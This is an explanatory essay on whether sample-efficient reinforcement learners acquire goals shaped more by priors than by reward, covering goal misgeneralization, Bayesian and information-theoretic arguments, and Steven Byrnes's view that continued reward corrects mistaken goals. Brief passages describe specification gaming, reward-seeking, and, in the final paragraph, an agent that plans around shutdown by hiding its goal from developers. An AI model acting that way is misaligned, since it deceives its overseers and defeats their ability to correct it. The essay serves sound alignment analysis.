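# Why highly sample-efficient agents may learn goals determined more by priors than by reward

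## Reward, goals, priors and sample efficiency

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. The training process scores the agent's behaviour, and an algorithm changes the agent so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more common. Programs that beat the best human players at Go were trained with this method, and AI companies now use it to turn language models into assistants and into agents that write software.

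Reward shapes what an agent does in the situations where it receives it. It may not determine the agent's goals in other situations, because several goals can fit the same rewards. When they do, the agent's priors partly determine which goal it learns. People who study the motives of future AI systems disagree about how large the influence of priors is, and in particular about how it changes when an agent can learn from very few rewards.

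### The reward loop

For example, an agent might be trained in a small maze that contains a piece of cheese. At each step, the agent observes its square and picks a direction. The reward function scores each step, giving 1 when the agent reaches the cheese and 0 otherwise, and each score is a reward signal. The agent's policy turns an observation into an action, and is usually a neural network that assigns a probability to every available move. At first the probabilities are nearly even, so the agent wanders. When it happens to reach the cheese, the training algorithm adjusts the network to make the moves that led there more likely. Policy gradient methods do this directly, making actions more likely in proportion to the reward that followed them.

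Many agents also learn a value function, an estimate of how much future reward a situation or plan will bring. Suppose each step of delay cuts the worth of a reward by a tenth. For an agent that walks straight to the cheese, the correct value of the square next to it is then 1, of the square before that 0.9, and of the one before that 0.81. The agent does not know these values. It starts with zeros and corrects its estimate after every step by a rule such as

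V(s) ← V(s) + α [r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

where s is the square the agent leaves, s′ the square it enters, r the reward for the step, γ the discount (0.9 here) and α the size of the correction, say 0.5. On the first successful run only the square next to the cheese changes, from 0 to 0.5. On the second run that square rises to 0.75 and the one before it goes from 0 to 0.225. The estimates creep backwards from the cheese one square per run, so a simple learner in a long maze needs a lot of runs.

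This procedure does not copy the reward function into the agent. The reward function is a few lines of training code, and its outputs are used to change the agent's network. A policy need not take the reward as an input. After training, the agent still pursues a goal, even if rewards are no longer computed. Its goal is what its behaviour aims at, including in situations it never met in training. The value function is closer to a motive than the reward function is, because it steers the agent's choices, but it is a learned estimate and can be wrong. If someone moves the cheese, the squares leading to its old location keep their high values until further runs correct them.

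### Two goals that earn the same reward

*What goals will AIs have?*, an online essay that lists hypotheses about a future AI agent, describes an experiment in which a neural network's goal differed from its reward function. The experimenters trained a tiny network to find cheese in a maze, and during training they always put the cheese somewhere in the top-right area. Both "get the cheese" and "go to the top-right corner, and once there, get the cheese" fit every reward the network received. When the experimenters later put the cheese somewhere else, the network went straight past it towards the corner.

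This is underdetermination, meaning that several goals fit all the rewards equally well. Researchers call the result in the maze goal misgeneralization, which means that in situations unlike those in training (out of distribution), an agent competently pursues an unintended goal that fitted the training rewards. A few training runs with the cheese in the bottom left would have separated the two goals, but even a million more with it in the top right would have left them tied.

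The prior, meaning everything that favours some learned goals over others before the rewards in question arrive, breaks a tie of this sort. It has several components.

- The architecture of the network and the learning algorithm make some patterns easier to pick up than others. This part of the prior is the agent's inductive bias. In the maze, a direction may simply have been easier for the network to latch on to than an object.
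- Pretraining is the training, usually on large amounts of text, that a language model gets before any reinforcement learning. A model that has read thousands of stories about mice might settle on the cheese where the tiny network settled on the corner.
- Earlier rounds of reinforcement learning count as well. An agent that has already solved a hundred mazes with an exit in the corner comes to the next maze with a habit.

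*What goals will AIs have?* lists several candidate goals for a language-model agent, including the developers' written specification, the intentions behind it, a distorted version of either, proxies that went along with high scores, such as knowledge or power, and reward itself. An agent whose goal was reward would show reward-seeking, meaning that it would reason about what will be rewarded or graded and act to obtain it. All of these goals could produce much the same behaviour on a well-supervised training task. One of the essay's arguments against expecting reward-seeking in particular is that rewards do not constrain what an agent does out of distribution, so the prior determines it. Bayes' rule gives some support to this blunt version of the claim, because evidence that two hypotheses predict equally well does not change the odds between them.

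### Sample efficiency and the driving lesson

A learner is more sample-efficient the fewer experiences or reward signals it needs to reach a given level of performance. This is different from learning quickly. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that AlphaZero, a program that taught itself board games, surpassed human world champions in days, while champions train for years. But AlphaZero played about 40 million games against itself to get there, which would take a person more than 4,500 years of nonstop play at an hour per game.

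Steven Byrnes, who researches the safety of AI systems that would learn as the brain does, gives the best-known illustration of the gap between people and machines. A person can learn to drive a car, or to operate a robot remotely, with minimal instruction and about 30 hours of practice. Getting an AI to do it has taken dozens of experts, 15 years and $5 billion. The comparison is loose because it measures human learning in hours and AI development in money and engineers. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, a 2026 online essay that disputes the size of the gap, gives more comparable figures. It reports that Waymo's cars have driven about 200 million miles autonomously on public roads, and Tesla's customers about 10 billion miles under supervision. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey of the field, Waymo reached roughly 450,000 trips a week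 across five American cities in 2025, with people off-site who can take over when necessary.

Readers of Byrnes's comparison objected that the 30 hours leave out most of the training. Evolution had already prepared the learner's eyes and muscles, and the learner had then lived for more than a dozen years, much of that time around cars. Engineers and lawmakers have also spent over a century adapting vehicles, signs, road markings and traffic rules to human abilities. Without these adaptations, many of the first motorists drove appallingly, even though they were experienced adults. One commenter concluded that pretraining and the design of the environment explain much of the gap, not better reward functions in the human brain. Byrnes replied that he had never claimed the reward functions explained it.

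He has also conceded, in a comment under *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, that the 30 hours can't be fairly compared with Waymo's data. His stronger point is that nobody has a generic learning algorithm that could learn from the equivalent of 18 years in virtual worlds, videos and books, then practise in a real car for 30 hours and drive like a person. The essay's author agreed that some algorithmic ideas are missing, but guessed there was a 60% chance that a much larger version of an existing method could learn to drive as well as a human from about two years of varied driving. Nobody has tested this.

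The exchange does settle that the 30 hours measure a learner together with its prior. An agent may need few rewards because it learns more from each one, or because its earlier training had already taught it most of what it needed, and we can't tell which from the number of hours alone.

### The gap in 2026

The size of the gap in sample efficiency between people and AI models depends on whether pretraining counts as part of the learning. If it does, the gap is very large. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's essay *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026) estimates that a person takes in about 200 million tokens (words or pieces of words) by adulthood, while the leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions. He concludes that people are "thousands to millions of times" more sample-efficient. In academic work on language, Frank's *Bridging the data gap between children and large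 language models* (2023) put the gap at a factor of roughly 10,000 to 100,000, and *Baby Scale* (2026) still treats the "data gap" as unexplained.

How much more sample-efficient humans are than models depends on what one counts as data. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* estimates that by the age of 12, a child's brain has received roughly 15 times the information in a 2026 text corpus through the eyes alone, which would eliminate the human advantage. Patel replies that blind and deaf people grow up just as intelligent on far less sensory input. This seems right as far as it goes, and makes it hard to believe that the sheer volume of sensory input explains the difference.

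Another candidate is size, since the brain has something like 100 trillion connections or more and larger networks learn more from the same data. Patel's answer rests on the "Chinchilla" scaling law, which Hoffmann and colleagues fitted to language models in 2022:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the model's prediction error, N its number of adjustable parameters and D the number of training tokens; the rest are constants, with α about 0.34 and β about 0.28. Size and data lower the error through separate terms. When training compute is split optimally between size and data, the size term is about 0.82 times the data term. An infinitely large model would remove the size term, so the data term could grow by a factor of 1.82 without raising the error. The data could then shrink by a factor of 1.82^(1/0.28), or about 8.5. Patel rounds this to ten, which is far smaller than a gap of thousands or more.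 The law describes current models trained on text and may not hold for brains, but it implies that enlarging current models will not close the gap.

Sample efficiency looks different if we take pretraining as given and ask how fast a system learns something new. *Reason to Play* (Botos, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) compared people and AI systems on unfamiliar video games in which colours replaced the names of objects, so players had to discover the rules by acting. It counted the steps players took to win a level for the first time.

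| Learner | Steps to first win (average of the games' medians) |
|---|---|
| People | 73 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro, a pretrained reasoning model | 65 |
| EfficientZero, which learns a model of the game and plans with it | 173, leaving out a warm-up on each game |
| Double DQN, a standard reinforcement learner that starts from scratch | 4,657 |

The language model did this without any change to its weights, purely from the record of play in its input. The figures are somewhat biased in its favor, because they cover only the levels that a player won and because the model's instructions included general hints about games of this type. Across all levels, the most successful language model, DeepSeek V3.2, won 65% and people won 75%.

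Other results fit the same split. In *PlayTrain* (2026), the one from-scratch learner that matched the average human score on a platform game needed 81 million steps. *Language and Experience* (2025) found that the median participant solved nine of ten new games within ten lives, while a from-scratch learner solved no levels. Language-model agents also did badly, never getting past one level per game, so their competence at new games is recent.

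By autumn 2026 the best models were close to people, or ahead of them, at learning unfamiliar games. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) introduced a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive environments and defines action efficiency as the number of moves a player needs to solve an environment on first contact. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, reports on its results page *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that the model used fewer actions than the median tested human on 96% of levels. *Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tests players on twenty text games whose hidden rules are new or run against common sense. In one, stealing a colleague's lunch leads to promotion and hard work does not. Players had five or ten attempts at each game. The top human players reached a peak score of 84.3, compared with 80.1 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and 76.2 for GPT-6 Astra. Averaged over all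 attempts, Claude was ahead, 61.0 to 53.5.

In these last tests, as in *Reason to Play*, the models adapted without changing their weights. Training that does change the weights still needs many attempts. Patel points out that a student may practise a textbook problem once or twice, while a common reinforcement learning method for language models generates hundreds to thousands of attempts per task. An agent that acquires lasting goals from a handful of rewards is therefore still mostly hypothetical.

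### The question

Suppose engineers build an agent that needs about as few rewards as a person does to change its lasting behaviour, and they choose its reward function carefully. At any point, several goals will fit the rewards the agent has received. Does the reward function or the prior determine which of these goals it learns?

One view is that priors largely determine a highly sample-efficient agent's goals, because many different goals fit the few rewards it learns from, and pretraining and inductive bias then determine which one it adopts. Byrnes, arguing for reward design, suggests instead that the agent keeps receiving rewards after it first learns a goal, so if the goal is mistaken, the agent will eventually get disappointing results and revise it. A third view is that developers will train agents for so long and on such varied tasks that the highest-scoring goals, perhaps including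 the pursuit of reward itself, will replace whatever the priors favoured. The most hopeful view is that an agent that learns a lot from little data will also learn good values from a modest number of good examples.

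## The case that priors decide when rewards are few

The argument that priors determine an efficient agent's goals exists mostly in pieces, in essays and forum comments. Put together, the pieces make roughly this chain:

1. An agent's goals depend on the rewards it has received and on its prior.
2. A reward can count for one goal and against another only if the two goals predict different rewards.
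3. Each reward carries a limited amount of information, so a handful of rewards leaves many goals that fit.
4. A highly sample-efficient agent settles on lasting goals after a handful of rewards.
5. So when such an agent settles, its prior largely determines which of the remaining goals it has, and even a well-designed reward function has had little influence on the outcome.

Few people would dispute that goals depend on both rewards and priors. The argument depends mostly on the premise that the agent settles on a goal early, which is a prediction about machines that mostly do not exist yet. Even if the premise is true, the agent's goals need not be bad, because if the prior happens to favour the goal the developers intended, the agent will learn that goal quickly.

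### Prior odds and evidence

The simplest way to make the argument precise is Bayes' rule in its odds form:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the probability of one hypothesis divided by the probability of another, before seeing the evidence. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the first hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the second is true. Multiplying the prior odds by the likelihood ratio gives the odds after seeing the evidence.

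We can apply this to goals by treating each goal as a hypothesis about what earns reward. Suppose that in the maze, the experimenters now sometimes put the cheese away from the corner, and their equipment sometimes misfires. A run ends in a reward that had a probability of 0.9 if cheese earns reward and 0.3 if the corner does. That reward favours the cheese 3 to 1. Suppose also that directions are so much easier for the network to learn than objects that it starts with odds of 1 to 1,000 for the cheese over the corner. After n such rewards, the odds are 3ⁿ to 1,000.

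The table gives the probability of the intended goal (the cheese), assuming the corner is the only alternative. It also includes an agent whose pretraining made the two goals equally likely, and a case where both goals predict the same rewards.

| Rewards received | Prior odds 1 to 1,000 | Even prior odds | Prior odds 1 to 1,000, both goals predict the same rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 50% | 0.1% |
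| 4 | 7.5% | 98.8% | 0.1% |
| 7 | 69% | 99.95% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 98% | 99.998% | 0.1% |

After four rewards, the agent with the unfavourable prior and the agent with even odds reach nearly opposite conclusions from the same experience, only because their priors differ, but after ten rewards they agree.

The number of rewards needed to reach even odds is the logarithm of the prior odds against the goal divided by the logarithm of the likelihood ratio. Here that is ln 1,000 / ln 3, or about 6.3. Because of the logarithm, a much worse prior requires only a few more rewards. Prior odds of a million to one against the goal require about 12.6. So the argument is strong for an agent whose goals settle within the first few informative rewards, but it weakens quickly if they settle later.

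The amount of evidence the agent extracts from each reward also matters. If an efficient agent could extract evidence worth 27 to 1 where a slower one extracts 3 to 1, three rewards would raise its probability for a goal from 0.1% to 95%. A few rewards would then provide a lot of evidence, but whether real efficient learners work this way is an empirical question.

In the last column of the table the likelihood ratio is 1, so no number of rewards moves the odds.

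Bayes' rule describes what an ideal reasoner could conclude from the rewards. Neural networks don't explicitly track the probability of each goal, so the rule is most useful here as a limit on what they can learn from the rewards. If the rewards give no evidence for the cheese over the corner, no training algorithm can find any in them. A network that still learns the right goal does so because of its prior or by luck.

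### How much a few rewards can rule out

With only two candidate goals, a few rewards do much to determine which one the agent learns. Real agents could have far more candidates. In a maze of five columns and four rows, for example, the agent's goal could be to reach any set of the 20 squares. Each square either earns a reward or does not, so there are 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, possible goals. Suppose for now that the agent starts with no preference among them.

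A yes-or-no reward carries at most one bit of information, enough to cut the number of candidates in half. Eight such rewards can come out in 2⁸ = 256 ways, so on average they leave at least 4,096 of the million candidates. In this maze they leave exactly 4,096, whichever eight squares the agent visits. In other situations an unusual series of rewards might leave only a few candidates, but then the more usual series leave more than 4,096.

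Most rewards carry less than one bit of information, because a reward the agent was going to get anyway is uninformative. If an agent succeeds 95% of the time, each yes-or-no reward carries about 0.29 bits on average. Singling out one goal in a million takes 20 bits, or about 70 such rewards. Finer scores can carry more, but a score with 1,024 levels reaches its maximum of 10 bits only if every level is equally likely.

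Twenty bits is also not much information for specifying a goal. By a common estimate, English text carries about one bit per character, so a 500-character description of a goal takes roughly 500 bits to specify. Eight bits from rewards is less than 2% of that.

The prior has to account for the rest. In *The Need for Biases in Learning Generalizations* (1980), the computer scientist Tom Mitchell argued that this is true of every learner. In the maze, for example, the agent has 12 squares left to see after eight visits. Of the 4,096 goals that still fit, half include any given unseen square and half leave it out, so an agent with no preference among those goals has no basis for going there or staying away. More visits do not help with the squares still unseen. After 19 squares, the agent is still evenly split on the last one. Mitchell concluded that a learner without bias can only memorise.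 By bias he meant anything, apart from agreement with the training examples, that leads a learner to prefer one generalisation to another, so bias in this broad sense is the same thing as the prior.

An agent with a strong bias might consider only the nine goals that consist of one complete row or one complete column. If it tries squares along a diagonal, each visit tests one row and one column. Once it finds a square that earns a reward, it needs one more visit to determine whether the row or the column is the goal. This takes at most five visits, compared with all 20 for the agent without preferences.

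The biased agent is more sample-efficient because it excluded 1,048,567 goals before it took a step. Its prior supplied about 17 of the 20 bits, leaving about three for the rewards to supply. If the developers wanted it to visit the four corners of the maze, it could not learn this from any number of rewards, because all nine of its candidate goals would be wrong. A softer prior that made the four corners unlikely but still possible would let it learn the goal after more rewards.

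Mitchell's argument applies equally to slow and efficient agents, so it does not by itself support the conclusion about efficient ones. Counting bits does support it, assuming each reward supplies the same amount of information to every agent. An agent needs 20 bits to single out one goal in a million, so an agent that does this with fewer rewards must get more of those bits from its prior.

### The Occam bound

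Learning theory has a general result that connects priors with the number of examples a learner needs. It is known as the Occam bound, after the principle that simpler explanations deserve preference. Applied to goals, it guarantees that a goal h which fits all the examples so far will also predict rewards accurately in new situations of the same kind, provided that the number of examples m satisfies

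m ≥ (ln 1/P(h) + ln 1/δ) / ε

P(h) is the prior probability of the goal, ε is the largest share of new situations in which the goal may predict the reward wrongly, and δ is the largest acceptable probability that the guarantee fails. An example is one situation together with its reward.

To derive the bound, suppose a goal h predicts the reward wrongly in more than a fraction ε of situations. The chance that it fits one randomly drawn example is below 1 − ε, and the chance that it fits m independent examples is below (1 − ε)ᵐ, which is at most e^(−εm). We want the total risk that any such goal fits all m examples to stay below δ, so we give each goal a share of that risk in proportion to its prior, δP(h). The priors add up to 1, so the shares add up to δ. Requiring e^(−εm) ≤ δP(h) and taking logarithms gives the bound.

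With ε and δ both at 0.05, a goal with a prior of 2⁻¹⁰ (about one in a thousand) needs 199 examples, and a goal with a prior of 2⁻¹⁰⁰ needs 1,447. Each halving of the prior adds about 14 examples.

These figures can support either side. The prior clearly affects how many examples a goal needs, as the argument requires. But the goal that needs 1,447 examples started out less probable by a factor of 2⁹⁰ (about 10²⁷), and about seven times as many examples are enough to overcome that. Someone who trusts reward design could reasonably find this encouraging.

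The bound guarantees less for an agent that learns from very few rewards. With 30 rewards, about one for each hour of the driving lesson, and ε = δ = 0.05, it guarantees nothing, even for a goal that was certain from the start. If we accept wrong predictions in 20% of new situations, it covers goals whose prior was at least about one in 20. An agent could still learn a less likely goal from 30 rewards, but the bound wouldn't guarantee that the goal was accurate.

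Three limits of the bound matter here.

- It is a sufficient condition, so a learner may succeed with far fewer examples. For the agent that considers only nine goals, all equally likely, the bound asks for 104 random examples, and the agent needs five visits that it chooses well.
- The examples have to be independent draws from one fixed source. In reinforcement learning, the agent's own behaviour determines which situations it meets, each situation depends on the one before, and the whole stream changes as the agent learns.
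- ε counts wrong predictions only in situations like those in training. When the cheese is always in the top right, "go to the top-right corner" makes no wrong predictions at all, so it passes the test perfectly.

### Sampling gaps and coverage gaps

The case of the corner points to an ambiguity in the argument, because goals can stay tied for two reasons. One is a sampling gap, in which the agent has not yet received enough rewards to separate them, though more of the same kind would. The other is a coverage gap, in which the goals earn the same rewards in every training situation, so more of the same would not help.

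Sample efficiency bears directly only on sampling gaps. If two goals differ in ordinary training situations, a slow learner will eventually receive enough rewards to tell them apart, but an agent that settles early may not. In a coverage gap, where training situations don't separate the goals, an agent that needs a billion rewards depends on its prior as heavily as one that needs ten. The network that ran past the cheese was a data-hungry learner, so its failure is good evidence that priors can determine goals, but not that sample efficiency makes this worse. Whether other experiments on underdetermined goals support the argument also depends on which kind of gap they involve.

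The conclusion extends somewhat beyond sampling gaps, which more rewards would close, because efficiency can also make coverage gaps more important in two indirect ways.

An efficient agent may settle on a goal before it meets the rare situations that would distinguish that goal from another. Suppose one training maze in a thousand has the cheese away from the corner. Only these mazes distinguish the goal of reaching the cheese from the goal of reaching the corner. An agent that settles after 30 runs has a 3% chance of having met one, while an agent that needs 3,000 runs has a 95% chance.

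The developers could include one of these mazes in the first 30, and one might be enough for an efficient agent. They would then be controlling the agent's goal by choosing which situations it trains on, without changing the reward function. This works for confusions the developers have thought of. A long and messy training run also catches some that nobody thought of, if they come up.

The other indirect effect comes from what efficient agents could do. Byrnes (2025), in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, criticises a proposal by the reinforcement learning researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton for agents that learn mainly from their own experience. In the comments, Byrnes describes better learning algorithms that he expects but nobody has invented yet. They would produce agents that learn from sparse rewards and relatively little data, and that could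 carry out plans unlike anything they had done before, such as a moon landing or a prison escape, successfully on the first try.

A highly sample-efficient agent evaluates a new plan with its value function, because the reward function produces no score until the agent has acted. The two functions can disagree out of distribution, where an inventive agent's plans often fall. The inventiveness that lets the agent manage with few rewards would therefore also take it into situations that those rewards do not cover. There its choices depend on how the value function generalises, which depends on the prior.

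This seems a better reason to connect efficiency with priors than the number of rewards alone. But it is a different argument, because it depends on what the agent attempts and would apply equally to an inventive agent that had needed a billion rewards to become inventive. Byrnes does not conclude that priors outweigh rewards, because he expects rewards to keep arriving after each new thing the agent tries.

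### The starting policy affects which rewards arrive

The calculations so far take the rewards as given. In reinforcement learning, the rewards depend on what the agent does, and a pretrained agent already tends to do some things and not others. The prior therefore also affects which rewards the agent receives.

Policy gradient methods make this easy to see. Take a simple policy that keeps an adjustable score for each action and turns the scores into probabilities. The expected change in the score of action a is proportional to

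π(a) × [r(a) − r̄]

where π(a) is the probability that the agent takes the action, r(a) is the reward for it and r̄ is the agent's average reward. Suppose pretraining has left an agent that does A on one attempt in ten and B on one attempt in a thousand. A and B both earn 1, and everything else earns 0. The expected push towards A is then 100 times the push towards B, although the reward function treats them alike. If B earned 2, the push towards A would still be 47 times as large.

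With unlimited attempts, the agent would eventually come to prefer B, because B's reward would still be above average after A had become dominant. But the agent has only about a 10% chance of trying B even once in its first hundred attempts. If its habits have settled by then, B's higher reward has probably made no difference.

A thought experiment from an online debate about the goals of trained agents describes an extreme case of this. MuZero is a DeepMind program that learned chess and other games by playing against itself. Suppose someone changes the fully trained program's reward function to give 1 for marching its king out unprotected towards the enemy pawns and 0 for everything else. MuZero has learned to keep its king safe, so none of its games reach the position that earns the reward. The value function therefore has nothing to learn from, and MuZero goes on playing sensible chess.

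Training a dog to sit by rewarding it with treats is a more ordinary example from the same proposal. The rule for handing out treats only partly determines what the dog learns. The result also depends on the dog already sitting sometimes, liking the treats, and being willing to try things. On this view, asking which goal a reward function implies makes little sense without specifying the learner.

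The other participant in the debate objected that a program that never receives a reward cannot improve at anything either. An agent must keep finding rewards to become highly capable through training. That takes a curious exploration policy, and a curious agent would tend to stumble on the higher-paying behaviour as well. This objection is fair for agents that start from scratch, but it is weaker for an agent already capable from pretraining, which can do a great deal without having explored much under the new reward function.

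A real case in the same debate was the boat in the video game CoastRunners. The agent was supposed to race, but it learned to circle in a lagoon, hitting objects that gave it points. The exploration explanation is that early in training the boat happens to turn in a circle and scores, which makes circling more likely. A circling boat rarely reaches the finish line, so it rarely receives whatever reward might be there.

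Byrnes classifies the case as specification gaming, meaning that the reward function gave points for something its designers did not want. That seems enough to explain the circling, since the game awarded points for hitting the objects and a boat that had explored the whole course might well have circled too. CoastRunners illustrates how early rewards can lead an agent to repeat the behavior that earned them, but it is weak evidence that the starting policy determined the result.

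Human behaviour provides a clearer case, and people are the most sample-efficient learners we have for comparison. Many people avoid highly addictive drugs because they do not want to become addicted, which Byrnes gives as an example of goal misgeneralization. The brain's reward function would score the drug highly, but the decision depends on the value function, which gives the plan to take it a low score, so the person never receives the reward. Some people who are already addicted take a medicine such as naltrexone, which in effect edits the reward function to agree with the value function. These choices are wise from the person's point of view, but they would be a failure for a designer who had counted on the reward function to determine what the person pursues. The cause, though, is a learned aversion and not necessarily anything innate.

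The strength of the exploration argument depends on how well future agents explore. Byrnes expects powerful learning algorithms to search widely and not get stuck on the first thing that works. For example, a chess program like AlphaZero learns early that losing the queen is bad, but still discovers good queen sacrifices later.

AlphaZero could do this because it played millions of games in which losing a queen had no consequences outside the game. An agent that learns from a few rewards in the real world has fewer opportunities to try things that look bad. It might compensate by choosing its experiments cleverly, as the agent that walked the diagonal did, but it can design a good experiment only if its prior includes the right possibilities.

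The argument also applies more strongly to today's language models than to the agents Byrnes mainly writes about. He says that the vast majority of these models' behavioural tendencies come from pretraining, and that reinforcement learning raises some of these tendencies above others. The agents he mainly writes about would get all or nearly all of their tendencies from reinforcement learning, so they would start with fewer habits that could keep them away from particular rewards.

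### Many goals that fit the reward

Commenters on Byrnes's post discussed at length how many goals a reward function leaves open. One worried that an AI would learn one of the "many many goals" compatible with its reward function, and probably not one of the few its developers hoped for. This commenter did not expect the AI to learn a goal that contradicts its rewards.

In theory, the developers could narrow the choice with a better reward function. The commenter thought this impractical because the reward function would have to correctly score decisions very unlike those in training, such as what kinds of sentient beings to create once a civilisation can build cities around other stars.

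The commenter usefully distinguished two ways an AI might end up with the goal of getting reward. In the first, that goal fits the rewards better than the intended goal does, so the reward function is at fault. In the second, both goals fit about equally well, and the AI adopts reward as its goal because that is simpler for its architecture, so the reward function is not to blame. In Bayesian terms, the likelihood ratio favours the wrong goal in the first case, while in the second it is close to 1 and the prior odds determine the outcome.

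The commenter's main example was human values. The commenter would like to fill the galaxies with simulated civilisations whose inhabitants live happy and interesting lives, but other people with the human reward function arrive at different goals. Someone might conclude that all sentient minds matter, whatever they run on, or that what matters is happy humans of flesh and blood. In the commenter's view, the brain's reward function does not discourage either conclusion.

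If an AI and a person of average intelligence start with the same values, then both become vastly more intelligent and think hard about what they want, they may end up with very different values. This is because they may have "different underlying priors for doing philosophical value reflection". The priors discussed so far make some goals more likely than others. Here the prior also covers how an agent revises its goals, including which arguments persuade it and which intuitions it refuses to give up. Two agents could therefore match on every reward and every ordinary preference and still revise their goals differently.

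The commenter thought that this could happen at several points:

- when the AI moves from habits and rules of thumb to reasoning explicitly towards goals;
- when it forms a picture of its own values, which might not match what it has been pursuing;
- when its basic concepts change and it has to work out what its old values now refer to;
- when it runs into philosophical puzzles such as Pascal's mugging, in which a tiny chance of an enormous payoff seems to outweigh everything else.

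Changing concepts are the least familiar item on the list. Skade, who also writes about alignment online, gives the example of an AI that values warmth and then learns that there are only moving particles. It might transfer the value to the motion of the particles, or conclude that warmth does not exist and drop the value. The transfer is probably easy for "tree", because almost any mind that studies the world will end up with a similar concept. It is harder for "happiness", because an AI that discovered which brain processes accompany happiness would still have to decide which of them to care about, and it may lack the intuitions people would use to decide.

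The commenter had suggested that a suffering computer program, known only through abstract reasoning, would not trigger any innate reward in humans. Byrnes disagreed. He argued that human social instincts respond to what a person is thinking about as well as to their surroundings, so just believing that a program is suffering can trigger them. If he is right, rewards can depend on some purely abstract conclusions, and giving an AI that type of reward function would leave fewer goals that fit its rewards equally well. He also says that these social instincts are poorly understood, so nobody can yet write such a reward function down.

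He was less certain about the main worry. He distinguished an AI that schemes and violently takes over from subtler failures, such as different priors for reflection, and said he had gone back and forth about which deserved more of his attention. He described, without endorsing, a popular view that avoiding the violent case would also take care of the subtle one, because the AI would be helpful, check before doing anything irreversible and assist with further research.

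The commenter argues from gaps in what training covers. Training never requires an AI to design the inhabitants of other solar systems, so a slow learner would depend on its prior for such questions as much as a fast one would. This argument supports the claim that priors can determine what matters most about an agent's goals, but it gives little support to the claim that the influence of priors grows as agents need fewer rewards.

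Byrnes and the commenter both thought it hopeless to look for a reward function that judges an AI's behaviour as good or bad and stays reliable up to superintelligence. They disagreed about what happens before then, particularly how many of an agent's mistakes later rewards would correct.

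## The case that continuing reward corrects mistaken goals

In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), Byrnes calls the choice of reward function by far the most important way for developers to influence the goals of an agent that learns as the brain does. One reason is that the agents he expects people to build never stop learning, so later rewards can correct a mistaken goal.

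### The influence of the reward function

A reward function is a tiny part of an agent's code, but Byrnes argues that it has a massive influence on what the agent ends up doing. If AlphaZero learns the board game Reversi with a reward of 1 for winning and −1 for losing, it gets better and better at winning. With the two numbers swapped, the same algorithm gets better and better at losing, which takes a different strategy.

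AlphaZero shows that reward can determine a goal when the prior is neutral and rewards are plentiful. It has no pretraining that favours either goal, it plays millions of games, and every game that ends in a win or a loss distinguishes between the two goals. The argument from priors, however, is about agents with strong priors and few rewards.

People are a closer comparison, because they learn from few rewards. Byrnes treats the brain as a reinforcement learner, which he admits is controversial among neuroscientists. In his account, the brain's reward function consists of innate drives, such as finding pain bad and finding food good when hungry. These drives determine how rewarding experiences are throughout life, so they count here as reward and not as part of the prior.

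Someone studying humans 100,000 years ago who expected their future desires to be distorted versions of whatever had been rewarding so far would not have predicted ice cream, video games, television or fentanyl. Byrnes argues that these were extraordinarily unlikely things for people to end up doing, and that people do them because they strongly trigger innate rewards.

This is good evidence that reward can lead efficient learners to things no prior would have suggested. But societies took thousands of years to invent ice cream, and a child who loves it after one spoonful benefits from other people's search. The reward function explains why ice cream caught on, but it is less informative about what a single agent will want after its first few rewards.

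### How disappointment corrects a goal

In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025), Byrnes describes two learning algorithms that run side by side throughout a person's life. One learns about the world and makes plans. When someone hears that the capital of Uganda is Kampala, this algorithm stores the fact without changing the person's desires. The other algorithm updates desires from rewards, so someone who tries a new activity and enjoys it will want to do it again. This algorithm works roughly like the value-function update in the maze.

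Byrnes claims that because the second algorithm keeps running, goal misgeneralization usually corrects itself:

1. In an unfamiliar situation, the agent's value function wrongly gives some plan a high value.
2. The agent carries out the plan.
3. The reward function scores the result, and the score is lower than the agent expected.
4. The learning algorithm lowers the value of the plan.
5. The situation is now familiar, and the agent no longer makes that particular mistake.

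In a comment under *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, he gives the example of an AI that is asked to improve a user's fitness, so it locks the user up and forces them to exercise forever. If the reward function turns out not to reward this, the update changes the AI's value function, and the AI "will say oops" and let the user go. Self-correction is limited here because the agent has to make the mistake first.

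These steps don't require a sample-efficient agent, but efficiency should speed them up. Suppose the maze agent values the corner at 1, and the corner is now empty and worth 0. With the update rule from the maze, each visit closes a fraction α of the gap, so after n visits the agent still values the corner at (1 − α)ⁿ. Bringing the value below 0.1 takes 230 visits if α is 0.01, but only four if α is 0.5. A large α is only a crude stand-in for efficiency, since it would make an agent overreact to noisy rewards. A better learner might infer from one empty corner that corners are worthless in every maze.

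Correction by continuing reward is a serious problem for the argument from priors, which assumes that an efficient agent settles on lasting goals after a handful of rewards. An agent that learns that quickly should also drop a goal after pursuing it earns less reward than expected a few times. For the goal to last, the agent has to learn more slowly after acquiring it, or stop encountering situations where pursuing it earns less than expected.

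The prior still has some influence during the correction. When the agent finds the corner empty, it learns that its goal was wrong, but not which goal is right. It might switch to cheese, or to yellow things, or keep going to the corner except when it can see that the corner is empty. Its prior favours one of these, just as it favoured the corner at first. If the new goal is also wrong, later rewards can correct it, as long as the agent reaches situations where pursuing the remaining goals would earn different rewards.

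### Training that ends and training that continues

In the maze experiment, the network ran past the cheese after training had ended. Its weights no longer changed, so it could have gone on making the same mistake forever. An agent of the kind Byrnes describes would still be learning at that point. He thinks this explains part of his disagreement with people who worry more about goal misgeneralization. They imagine a fixed set of rewards followed by deployment, while he imagines rewards that keep arriving as long as the agent acts.

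Today's language models mostly fit the first picture, and developers make the corrections between versions. Byrnes calls this "the usual agent debugging loop". Developers train an agent and watch what it does. If they don't like the result, they switch it off, change the reward function or the training environment, and try again. For the boat that circled in the lagoon, they might add rewards for passing waypoints along the course.

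He expects this to work well for quite a while and then fail badly. An agent that is good enough at planning will see that its developers might switch it off or change it, and will plan around that as it would around any other obstacle. For example, if it suspects they would object to its goal, it might hide the goal from them.

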